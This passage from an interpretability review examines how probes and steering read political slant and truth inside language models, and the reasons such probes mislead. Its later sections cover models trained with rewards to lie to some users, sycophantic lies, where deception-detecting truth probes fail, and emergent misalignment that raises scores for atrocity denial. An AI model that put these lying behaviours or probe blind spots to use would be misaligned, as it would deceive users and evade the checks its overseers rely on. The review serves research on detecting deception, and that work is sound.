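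Predicting a politician's party is harder without their name. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B and fitted probes to predict the author's party from the text alone. At layer 18, the probe reached an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Probes on the first five layers did little better than chance, and performance levelled off from about layer 14. The model's direct answers about the author's party were correct only 64.4 percent of the time. Subtracting one party's average activations from the other's, a cruder method, gave a direction with an AUC of only 0.715, so a poor result from this method does not mean that the information is missing.

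Members of the two parties also tweet about different subjects, so a probe can predict party partly from topic. Tam broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Two of the features that best predicted party combined a topic with an opinion about it. One responded to attacks on the government over taxes, immigration enforcement and energy, and the other to tweets about voting rights.

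The direction can also track style. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) applied it to 84 prompts, and the post-trained model's average score was slightly Republican even though its answers were balanced. Most of this offset was a constant that reflected the average congressional tweet. The feature that contributed most to the remainder responded to numbered points, citations and formal language, and 18 of its 20 strongest examples were Republican tweets. A probe for Chinese state media could similarly mistake any text that sounds like an official report for state media.

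Such probes may also be unreliable for detecting endorsement. Kim and colleagues ran their probes over essays as the models wrote them. In a balanced essay on abortion, the reading turned conservative at the words "abortion is the intentional termination of a human life", which the model had introduced with "pro-life advocates argue that". The model was reporting the claim, not asserting it. This is only one example, but it suggests that the probe tracks the position the words express, whether or not the model adopts it.

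### Pushing the model towards a perspective

To steer the models, Kim and colleagues reused the fitted weights as directions. For every token that the model wrote, they changed the activation of the most predictive heads:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, so a given α has a comparable effect on different heads. A positive α should make the text more conservative. The researchers collected 1,134 short statements generated with α between −30 and 30, on nine issues such as immigration and gun control. GPT-4o rated the statements' slant, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people on a sample of 21 statements. When the researchers changed at least 64 heads, α and the rated slant correlated at 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion.

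In Llama 2, steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering heads in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022. Heads in the later layers also predicted the politician's ideology, but steering them had no measurable effect on the slant of the text.

A direction learned from English text also affects answers in other languages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested seven models in 14 languages with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. They steered only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the directions as the difference between average activations on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts, and applied them to a quarter of the model's attention heads. Steering shifted its answers as intended in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so these languages share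 at least part of the representation. If the same is true of state narratives, a Chinese question might lead a model to answer in an official voice that it could also use in English. But the study did not test Chinese, and it did not steer the model in Russian.

Steering can also damage the text. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, fewer than 40 percent of texts were coherent at steering strengths beyond 30 in either direction. Gurgurov and colleagues found that liberal steering at strength 25 raised the average number of unusable answers in Turkish from 0.6 to 32.8, while in English it stayed below 2. The measured shift in Turkish is therefore based on far fewer answers.

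Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 18 on 150 prompts, most of them unfinished political sentences. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage. When steered right, it wrote that the policy would "be a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, in an apparently invented quotation. On the minimum wage, the left-steered completion cited the Economic Policy Institute, a progressive think tank, and the right-steered one cited the libertarian Cato Institute. Steering also changed some responses to prompts with no explicit political content. The model recommended moving to Portland or Seattle when steered left and to Tulsa or Omaha when steered right, but its advice on home energy hardly changed.

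These completions are some of the best evidence that the direction represents a voice. The model adopted the other side's sources, vocabulary and favourite cities along with its conclusion. In the invented quotation, the model also reports a claim instead of asserting it, so a slant rating can't measure endorsement here, just as it couldn't for commercial models' answers about China.

The results were inconsistent, though. The model produced text opposing the repeal of Obamacare whichever way it was steered. Ablating the direction produced a neutral description of Bernie Sanders, but the output still described Medicare for All as a step back for patient care. Tam suggests that the model may represent partisanship along several directions, or that later layers may restore what the ablation removed.

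### What post-training changes

Comparing base and post-trained models helps to distinguish the voice a model can write in from its output policy. Tam found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own voice, and wrote as "we" when continuing a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union. The post-trained version described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions. The base model's scores on the partisan direction ranged from −0.5 to 1.25 across the 84 prompts, while the post-trained model's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39.

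The base model already had these voices, and post-training seems to have made the model less likely to use them without being asked. The scores are weaker evidence of this than the text, because Tam fitted the direction to the post-trained model's activations and did not fit a separate probe to the base model.

Tam then steered the base and post-trained models along individual features, such as the one for attacks on the Biden administration. The base model produced text calling diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained model still produced a balanced description. Tam concludes that post-training cut the link between partisan features and the text. That is probably too strong, because steering along the whole partisan direction did change the post-trained model's text in the earlier experiments. A single feature also moved the partisan score only about an eighth as much as the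 whole direction did at the same strength. Post-training may only have increased the steering strength needed to produce partisan text.

In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across layers. They asked Llama 3 8B to judge whether higher taxes on the rich would be good for society, and read off the next token that each layer favoured. With rightward steering, the later layers favoured "negative", but the last two switched to "subject", which would begin an answer calling the question subjective. This looks like an output policy that overrides an opinion late in the computation. The researchers had induced that opinion by steering, so it wasn't necessarily the model's real one.

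### One axis or many

American politics suits this research unusually well because a single scale from liberal to conservative captures so much of it. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well in countries with less polarised politics. State propaganda also does not fit neatly at either end of that scale. For example, the Chinese government defends public ownership, which Americans associate with the left, together with strong central authority and national tradition.

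Hu and colleagues tested the effect of mixing such positions on a single axis. They used GPT-4o to write about 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements from news headlines, and sorted them into economic, diplomatic, civil and social dimensions. They then computed separate directions for each dimension in eight models, using three methods. In Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a similarity of 0.85 with the one for state authority over civil liberties, a right-wing position, at layer 8, but −0.17 at layer 28. A direction for "the left" from an early layer could therefore also have included support for state authority. The separate directions also worked better than a single left-right direction on statements from other sources. However, because GPT-4o wrote the training statements, the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o imitates each side.

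A perspective may include the relations between directions as well as the directions themselves. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told eight models to respond either as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, and recorded how each model represented more than 9,000 common words. They also built 33 axes from pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or soft and hard. In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, a word's position between liberal and conservative was unrelated to its position between good and bad (r = 0.02). With the liberal persona, the model placed words that leaned liberal closer to good (r = 0.75), and with the conservative persona it placed words that leaned conservative closer to good (r = 0.79). Many other relations between axes also changed in similar ways across the models.

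If an official Chinese voice works like this, adding one vector may reproduce only part of it. The model might also have to associate "stability" more closely with "good" and "opposition" with "chaos". Steering experiments that use a single direction could then underestimate how much of the voice the model has learned.

Frames are another candidate, since state media can promote a position by choosing how to present accurate facts. A frame is a mental structure that makes some aspects of a subject stand out, such as the idea of the nation as a family. Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, studied two versions of this idea, the "strict father", who stands for discipline, and the "nurturing parent", who stands for care. They gave Llama 3 8B a sentence about how each frame treats misbehaviour and replaced the frame's name with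 random noise, so the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored the original activations one layer and token at a time. The model gave the correct answer again when they restored an early layer at the end of the frame's name, or a layer in the second half of the network at the end of the prompt.

At layer 17, a probe that used one of the activation's 4,096 numbers identified stories that evoked each frame, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.81 and 0.88. But there were only about 39 stories per group, so each test used about 16 stories. The researchers removed the words "strict" and "nurturing", but every strict-father story still contained "father" and many contained "discipline", so the probe may have recognised this vocabulary rather than the frame. They also did not steer the model, so we don't know whether it uses this number when it writes.

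### Why successful steering does not locate a belief

If a direction in a model's activations predicts what a given speaker would say, and steering along it makes the model say it, that is good evidence that the model represents how that speaker talks, but it doesn't show that the model believes what the speaker says. The same vector makes Llama 3.1 call Medicare for All a fairer way to provide healthcare or a nightmare, depending on the vector's sign, so if steering revealed beliefs, the model would have to hold both views.

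Steering also works on events that happened after the model's training data ends. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 2 neutral descriptions of a 2023 car workers' strike and a 2024 law on nuclear energy. The model praised the law's environmental benefits when steered left and its limits on Russian and Chinese fuel when steered right. Because the model cannot have stored claims about the law, the direction apparently encodes something more general that lets the model produce what a left-wing or right-wing speaker would say about a new subject.

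Some steered text contradicts itself. At a steering strength of 20, Llama 2 wrote that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, and in the next sentence that marriage is between a man and a woman. If steering had changed what the model treats as true about marriage, we would expect the two sentences to agree. It more likely pushed the model towards a conservative voice and only partly overcame its usual answer.

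Strong steering may also change which claims the model treats as true while it writes, and the personas tested by Kozlowski and colleagues did shift the readings of truth probes. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the steered model uses the claim in other tasks. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025), the conference paper that preceded the thesis, began to test this by steering a model while it did other political tasks. The directions carried over well to detecting bias in texts but less well to simulating votes. If a single political conviction governed everything the model did, it should have affected both tasks.

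We also can't tell from a direction which texts created it. A model could learn how a senator talks from the senator's speeches or from opponents who quote them, and the official Chinese line from Xinhua or from foreign newspapers that criticise Xinhua. Kozlowski and colleagues come closest to linking the personas to training text. They trained small word-embedding models, which represent each word as a vector, on separate collections of liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the liberal and conservative embeddings correlated with the differences between the large models' personas, at 0.64 on average. We would expect this if the personas came from partisan text, but the researchers did not control the large models' training data.

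The further-trained versions of Llama 2 that Waight's team made would allow a more direct test, because they differ only in the added text. Researchers could fit the same probe for an official speaker to each version and see whether scripted news strengthens the probe's direction most. They could then ablate that direction and check whether the favourable answers about China disappear. A positive result would show that the added text had strengthened the model's representation of an official speaker and that the answers depended on it, but not that the model had come to treat the speaker's claims as true.

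## Truth probes and what they measure

To find out whether a model treats a state's claims as true, researchers need a measure of truth based on the model's internal states rather than on what it writes. The usual candidate is a truth probe. Researchers have built these probes in several ways since 2022, but have repeatedly found that probes that seemed to detect truth were partly detecting something else. Nearly all of these experiments use simple facts, such as which country a city is in, rather than state narratives.

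### Searching for truth without labels

A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes even if its activations contain better information. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to extract that information without telling the probe which answers were correct. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). Their method, contrast-consistent search, maps the activations for each version to a probability p that it is true. It chooses the mapping that minimises the average of this quantity over all the pairs:

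[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this loss zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The researchers also subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect the last word.

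Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the method's accuracy on that model stayed above 82 percent. UnifiedQA therefore seems to have represented some correct answers internally that it didn't give. The extra text may have disrupted its answers in general rather than led it to imitate errors, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect and most of the other models were unaffected.

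Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Suppose that every question comes with the opinion of a character called Alice. A probe that gives 1 to the version Alice agrees with and 0 to the other also brings both terms to zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem in practice in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, where an unsupervised method found a character's opinion instead of the truth. If the texts quoted a state newspaper instead of Alice, the same method might find agreement with the newspaper.

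*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) partly fixes this by sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If the questions Alice answers with yes are in one cluster and the questions she answers with no are in another, this removes her opinion from the comparison. The method only helps with distractions that the clustering picks up. Later researchers mostly kept the idea that activations can contain more information than the output, but went back to using labelled examples.

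### Steering towards truthful answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used labels from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They fitted a probe to each attention head of LLaMA 7B, and the best probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3 percent accuracy. They then shifted the activations of the most predictive heads towards "true" during generation, using the formula that Kim and colleagues later used for political slant. In Alpaca, a post-trained version of LLaMA, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The score includes informativeness because a model can avoid all falsehoods by replying "I have no comment", which the steered model did more often as the steering strength increased.

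In a comparison on LLaMA 7B, the choice of steering direction made a large difference to the score. The score was 30.5 percent without steering, 31.2 percent with a random direction, 33.4 percent with the direction from contrast-consistent search, 34.8 percent with the probe's own weights, and 42.3 percent with the difference between the average true and false activations. A direction can therefore be good for detecting truth but poor for changing the model's answers.

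It is also unclear whether the steering acted on truth. Answering a TruthfulQA question well often means not endorsing a popular belief, so the researchers may have steered the model to sound like a careful speaker. However, steering with the same directions slightly improved accuracy on three other knowledge tests, including from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on questions people had typed into a search engine, which suggests that the effect was not limited to misconceptions.

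### One direction for many facts

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used thousands of simple statements written from templates, about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, to avoid the ambiguous and confusing statements in earlier datasets. In Llama 2, the activations for true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. In the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 percent accurate on Spanish vocabulary, even though the two subjects have no obvious common feature besides truth.

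Marks and Tegmark then added the direction to the activations of false statements and asked the model to label them "TRUE" or "FALSE". With D as the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", they measured:

effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 1 means that the model labels shifted false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. In the 13-billion-parameter model, shifting false statements towards true along the difference between averages had an effect of 0.85, and shifting true statements towards false had an effect of 0.97. The effects were 0.33 and 0.52 when the shift used the weights of an ordinary logistic probe, which classified statements about equally well. This is good evidence that the model uses the difference between averages when it judges a statement. But the model only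 had to produce a label, so the experiment did not test whether it would also draw conclusions from the altered statement.

### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on statements without "not" failed on statements with it. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions instead of one. In simplified form, the activation for a statement is:

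h ≈ average + τ·g + τ·s·q

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the general truth direction, and q is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along g + q, and negated ones along g − q. A probe that has learned g + q gives a negated statement this score:

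(g + q) · τ(g − q) = τ(|g|² − |q|²)

If g is longer than q, the probe still works. If they are equally long, it can't separate true statements from false ones, and if q is longer, it reverses the two. All three cases seem to occur within a single model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes fitted to affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but misclassified almost every negated statement in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers they worked on both kinds. Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in Llama 2, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements were first opposite, then perpendicular and finally aligned.

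The early layers may represent how closely two things are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" both look true, even though the second is false. Repetition in state media could strengthen the association between "China" and "democracy" without affecting what the model treats as true. A probe that gives a high score to both "China is a democracy" and "China is not a democracy" is probably detecting this association.

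Bürger and colleagues propose solving this by training on both kinds of statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of their method that fits one direction for truth and one for polarity, then trains a small classifier on each activation's positions along those two directions. Bürger and colleagues report about 94 percent accuracy on lies that models told in 52 scenarios.

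### Likelihood and common assent

True statements are often also likely text. Among affirmative statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the probability Llama 2 assigned to the text. Among negated statements it was −0.63, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. A probe that works on both sets can't just be measuring likelihood. They also fitted probes to likely and unlikely endings of texts that state no facts, and these probes did worse than chance where truth and likelihood conflicted. However, in the 13-billion-parameter model, the likelihood direction was also fairly effective at changing the model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" labels, which remains unexplained.

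It is harder to rule out that truth probes measure common assent. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that they therefore can't distinguish truth from what most people, or most educated people, believe. One of their true statements is "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". Russia annexed Sevastopol in 2014, and a Russian state outlet would label the sentence false. A single example hardly affects the probe, but it shows that even labels for statements about where cities are can depend on a political position.

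TruthfulQA helps somewhat because its questions cover topics where truth and popular belief differ. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests this difference without a probe. Its prompts contain claims that are obviously true or false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, and the model then judges common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between relying on what is true and what sounds true. More training therefore does not steadily fix the problem, and checkpoints from the same pretraining run may behave differently.

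In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation of where truth directions come from. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts. Later it learned to separate true from false, because telling the two kinds of text apart helped it predict what came next. If large models learn in this way, the truth direction reflects which statements tend to appear together. State news mixes contested claims with accurate dates, names and statistics, and this could move the contested claims towards "true", though no one has shown that it does.

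### A probe with two axes

The objections about Alice, negation and common assent have the same structure. Suppose a model represents only whether a statement is true and whether the speaker endorses it, each as 1 or −1. Ordinary facts are at (1, 1), because they are true and people assert them, and ordinary falsehoods are at (−1, −1). The difference between the two groups' averages is (2, 2), so a probe fitted to these examples learns the direction (1, 1), and its score is the sum of the two coordinates.

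Now take a false claim that a state newspaper asserts. It sits at (−1, 1) and scores 0, exactly on the boundary. So does a true claim that the newspaper denies. Adding both kinds of mixed case to the training set, in equal numbers with the ordinary ones, moves the average of the true statements to (1, 0) and that of the false ones to (−1, 0). The probe then learns (1, 0), the truth axis:

| Statement | Position | Score of a probe fitted to ordinary cases | Score of a probe fitted to all four cases |
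|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the speaker endorses it | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| False, and the speaker rejects it | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| False, and the speaker endorses it | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| True, and the speaker rejects it | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |

The direction of this kind of probe depends on the share of mixed examples. If that share is m, the direction is (1, 1 − 2m), and the false but endorsed claim scores −2m. With one mixed example in ten, the score is only −0.2.

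Testing the probes on ordinary facts would not expose this failure, since both classify them perfectly. The newspaper's false claim can also score well above 0. If endorsement varies three times as strongly as truth in the activations, the ordinary cases sit at (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the false claim, at (−1, 3), scores 8, close to the 10 that an ordinary fact scores.

### Perfect aliasing

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) tested a real case of this ambiguity with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It replies with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so no letter always stands for the same answer.

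On ally trials, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always identical. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing: a probe fitted only to these trials could be measuring either. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so for any such probe:

AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

In one experiment, repeated with three random seeds, Gemma 2 9B was trained with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes fitted to ally trials had an average AUC for the truth of 0.006 on rival trials, which is almost perfectly backwards. Probes fitted to both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the training taught the model to hide the truth. At that layer, the prescribed-answer axis outweighed the truth axis, and fitting a probe to both kinds of trial let it correct for this.

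Aliasing does not always cause a failure. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer, and the ally-only probes still reached 0.815 and 0.969 on them. The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison was uneven. Because the prompt stated the bit, the probes may have read a retained copy of it. In a follow-up, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 at a later layer, so it was not just reading a copied word. However, the model in this version was instructed to lie, not trained to. Adding the mixed direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma changed at most 2 of 1,000 lies into true answers, so there is little sign that this model used the direction when it answered.

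For state media, ordinary facts are like the ally trials. The official line and independent evidence agree on them, so only claims on which the two disagree can show which one a probe tracks.

### The effect of context

Ideally, the facts represented in a model would stay the same whatever text comes before the question. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 instructions to lie to rivals, without changing its weights. The AUC for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when he refitted the probe for each instruction, but stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 when he used a single probe fitted to one reference instruction. So a researcher who fits one truth probe to Chinese prompts and another to English ones could find a large difference that comes mostly from the fitting. But keeping one probe fixed is not always better. The AUC of probes from the original game fell as low as 0.282 when he applied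 them to a version in which the model had to work out the bit. Jayabahu cites work by Adarsh and colleagues that may explain such failures: context rotates and rescales the truth direction without destroying it.

Some sensitivity to context is reasonable in a truth probe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead change what the model believes. If a truth probe gives a higher score to a state news article's main claim after the model reads the article, the score alone can't show whether the model took the article as evidence or is tracking what the article asserts.

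### How general truth directions are

Researchers disagree about whether models have one truth direction or many. Some found that a probe trained on one task failed on others, and that the directions for different tasks were almost perpendicular. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), however, reports that probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalised well, and that the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

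Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both are right, because truth directions of different generality coexist. They tested five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes fitted to any one kind worked well on the others. The same probes performed close to chance (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to a science question because a user claiming expertise preferred another. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user expected false statements. A probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on each of them.

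The researchers also explain why earlier comparisons of directions were misleading. Activations vary a lot along fewer than a hundred directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, where a probe's weights are mostly noise. They therefore weighted the comparison between two probes a and b by the covariance Σ of the test data:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

This measure explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. Two directions that look perpendicular may therefore measure nearly the same thing in practice.

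Probes fitted to other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the post-trained version. Comparisons of a state narrative's truth score before and after post-training have to allow for such shifts in probe performance. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the general truth direction made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while steering along most of the narrower directions made it slightly better.

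Different models seem to organise kinds of fact in similar ways. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) fitted separate truth directions for many categories of fact in 14 small models. The arrangement of these directions was similar in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correcting for measurement error. This makes it more plausible that a finding about one model will hold for another. But these studies vary only the kind of fact and not the language, so a probe fitted to English facts would need testing on Chinese ones before anyone could use it to compare a claim across the two languages.

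### Why state narratives are hard to score

Fitting a truth probe requires statements labeled true or false, and checking its result on a new statement requires knowing whether that statement is true. Much of what states say has no neutral label. Whether "China is a democracy" is true, for example, depends on the definition of democracy. The probe will still score the sentence, and a score of 0.9 could mean that the model treats the claim as a fact, that it applies a broad definition of democracy, or that the sentence resembles things people commonly assert.

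The datasets that Ying's team used make the last possibility more worrying. The labels for their ethical "truths" rest on general agreement about which actions are right, such as giving a jury correct information. Their fictional truths include the statement that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. Probes fitted to empirical facts also scored these as true, although Frodo never existed. So a statement can score highly when it is only correct according to the relevant texts, and by that standard "China practises whole-process people's democracy" is correct too, as a description of official doctrine.

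A truth probe would miss slant that comes only from an article's choice of facts, as it can in Russian and Ukrainian reports on territory. Even a perfect probe would give every sentence in such an article a high score. Researchers could instead write out the conclusion a reader would probably draw and test that, but they would have to decide what the article implies, which the two sides often dispute.

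The best material for a probe would be specific claims that a government made and evidence later refuted, together with true claims that it denied. For decades, the Soviet government blamed Germany for the Katyn massacre of 1940, which the Soviet secret police had carried out. "Germany carried out the Katyn massacre" is therefore a (−1, 1) claim, and "The Soviet secret police carried out the Katyn massacre" is a (1, −1) claim. With enough such pairs, in affirmative and negated form, a researcher could separate truth from the official line. But the Soviet government admitted responsibility in 1990, and most text about Katyn now gives the correct account, so truth and common assent coincide again. They might still differ in unsettled disputes, but those have no agreed label for the researcher to give the probe.

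## Role-play, reported belief and the model's own endorsement

Outdated science supplies many more false but endorsed claims than Katyn does. Educated people in the nineteenth century believed that an invisible substance called the aether carried light waves, and nobody seriously disputes that they were wrong. A model playing Charles Darwin should assert this claim, and researchers can check whether its activations also begin to represent the claim as true.

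### Fifteen historical personas

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran this test on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, another language model wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. The main comparison is between two categories that cover similar topics and are both false today, so truth stays the same while the persona's likely endorsement varies. The persona would probably have accepted the "era-believed" statements and rejected the "era-false" ones.

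The researchers changed the model's character in five ways:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction, describing the persona
- up to 32 questions and answers about the persona's life, placed before the test
- persona finetuning, which is further training on 300 answers in the persona's voice
- Open Character Training, which trains the model on a written account of the character's voice and worldview and then on its own reflections in character
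- emergent misalignment, an effect in which training on a narrow set of bad answers, here wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects

The last of these has no historical persona and serves as a comparison. The role-play mostly worked. Llama identified itself as the persona every time with the system prompt, 98.4 percent of the time after persona finetuning, and only about half the time with 32 biographical answers.

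To measure what changed inside, the researchers used a truth probe fitted to Marks and Tegmark's simple facts. Raw probe scores shift with the format of the prompt and with training, so they put each score s on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − mean false) / (mean true − mean false)

Suppose false statements score an average of −4 and true ones 6. A statement that scores −2 then gets (−2 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.2, a fifth of the way from false to true. If, after training, the averages are −3 and 7 and the statement scores 0, it gets (0 + 3) / (7 + 3) = 0.3. The lift is the difference, +0.1.

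They also tested behaviour. They made the model assert a false claim, then asked whether it was sure, given that many experts disagree. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claim defended when challenged | Claim used in further reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
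| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not fully comparable. The shift for character training, measured at layer 30, is the change for era-believed statements minus the change for era-false ones. The shift for emergent misalignment covers false claims about historical atrocities, while its behavioural rates cover 13 kinds of claim, including simple geographical errors.

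Persona finetuning changed the model's voice far more than its truth scores. Era-believed statements ended at 0.43 on the calibrated scale, but they must have started at about 0.38, presumably because discarded theories sound more plausible than most falsehoods. True claims that the persona would have accepted scored 0.86. The finetuned models defended those true claims 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent for era-believed claims and 0.5 percent for era-false ones. When a model retracted a claim, it often stayed in character. For example, a model playing Darwin might concede the point about the aether while still speaking as Darwin.

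Unlike persona finetuning, character training raised the scores of false claims the persona held and lowered those of modern truths that the persona's era rejected. But its effect is harder to interpret because it also rotated the truth direction a long way, with a cosine similarity of only 0.40 between the old and new probes at layer 56. The gap between era-believed and era-false statements at that layer was +0.201 with a refitted probe and +0.04 with the original probe and its original calibration. Jayabahu had warned that refitting a probe for each condition can create differences like this. Keeping the original direction but recalculating the true and false averages gave a gap of +0.39, so at least some of the change probably lay along the original truth direction.

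### A small lift and a large gap

Sturgeon and colleagues also report that persona finetuning opened a gap of +0.93 between era-believed and era-false statements, and that the system prompt opened one of +0.86. These figures seem to conflict with a lift of only +0.05, but they use raw probe scores, which are not fractions of the distance from false to true. They are also differences between two changes:

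gap = (change in era-believed score) − (change in era-false score)

At layer 30, persona finetuning with its system prompt lowered the average score by 0.07 for era-believed claims and by 1.67 for era-false claims. The gap between these changes is 1.60, even though the era-believed claims did not move towards "true". Scores fell in every category, including simple truths that any era would accept, and fell least for claims the persona would have believed. A researcher who saw only the gap could easily conclude that the model had adopted Darwin's beliefs.

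On Llama, part of the gap did not depend on the persona either. Thirty-two biographical answers about the right person produced a gap of +0.88 at that layer, but answers about other historical people produced +0.67 and neutral encyclopedia facts +0.33. On Qwen, only the answers about the right person produced a positive gap.

### A separate direction for endorsement

The truth probe did not score era-believed statements, which are falsehoods the persona would endorse, above era-false ones, although it should have if it measured what a persona would endorse. Before any comparison of personas, era-believed statements scored −1.10 and era-false ones −0.97, while truths that the persona would also have accepted averaged +0.41. Sturgeon and colleagues then fitted a second linear probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements directly. It was 95.2 percent accurate, and its direction had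 a cosine similarity of −0.003 with that of the truth probe, no closer than two random directions would be.

The model's activations therefore contain information that distinguishes endorsed falsehoods from rejected ones, but this truth probe uses little of it. The scores are stronger evidence of this than the cosine, which Ying and colleagues showed can be misleading.

It is less clear what the second probe detects. Under the instructions, era-believed statements were to be superseded theories and mainstream misconceptions, while era-false statements were to include invented historical events. A probe could separate the two by detecting famous old theories, without any representation of who held them. A test on official claims could rule this out by using falsehoods that the government rejects but that are as familiar as its own claims, for example because a rival government repeats them.

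### Atrocity denial after bad medical advice

Although the models were trained on wrong medical advice, emergent misalignment raised truth scores most for statements denying historical atrocities in all three models tested (+0.29 in Llama, +0.16 in Qwen 3 8B and +0.41 in Qwen 2.5 14B). Praise for leaders responsible for atrocities came second or tied for second. In Llama, scores for simple factual errors rose by only 0.01.

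Some of these statements closely resemble state narratives. The instructions for the denial category mention the Armenian genocide, which Turkey's government does not accept as genocide. One of the statements of praise is that Mao's campaigns "created a prosperous and harmonious China without significant cost". The researchers report average lifts for whole categories, so it is unknown how much the scores for these particular claims changed. The statements also mix factual claims with value judgements, such as calling Hitler a visionary, and a higher score for such a statement could reflect a change in either.

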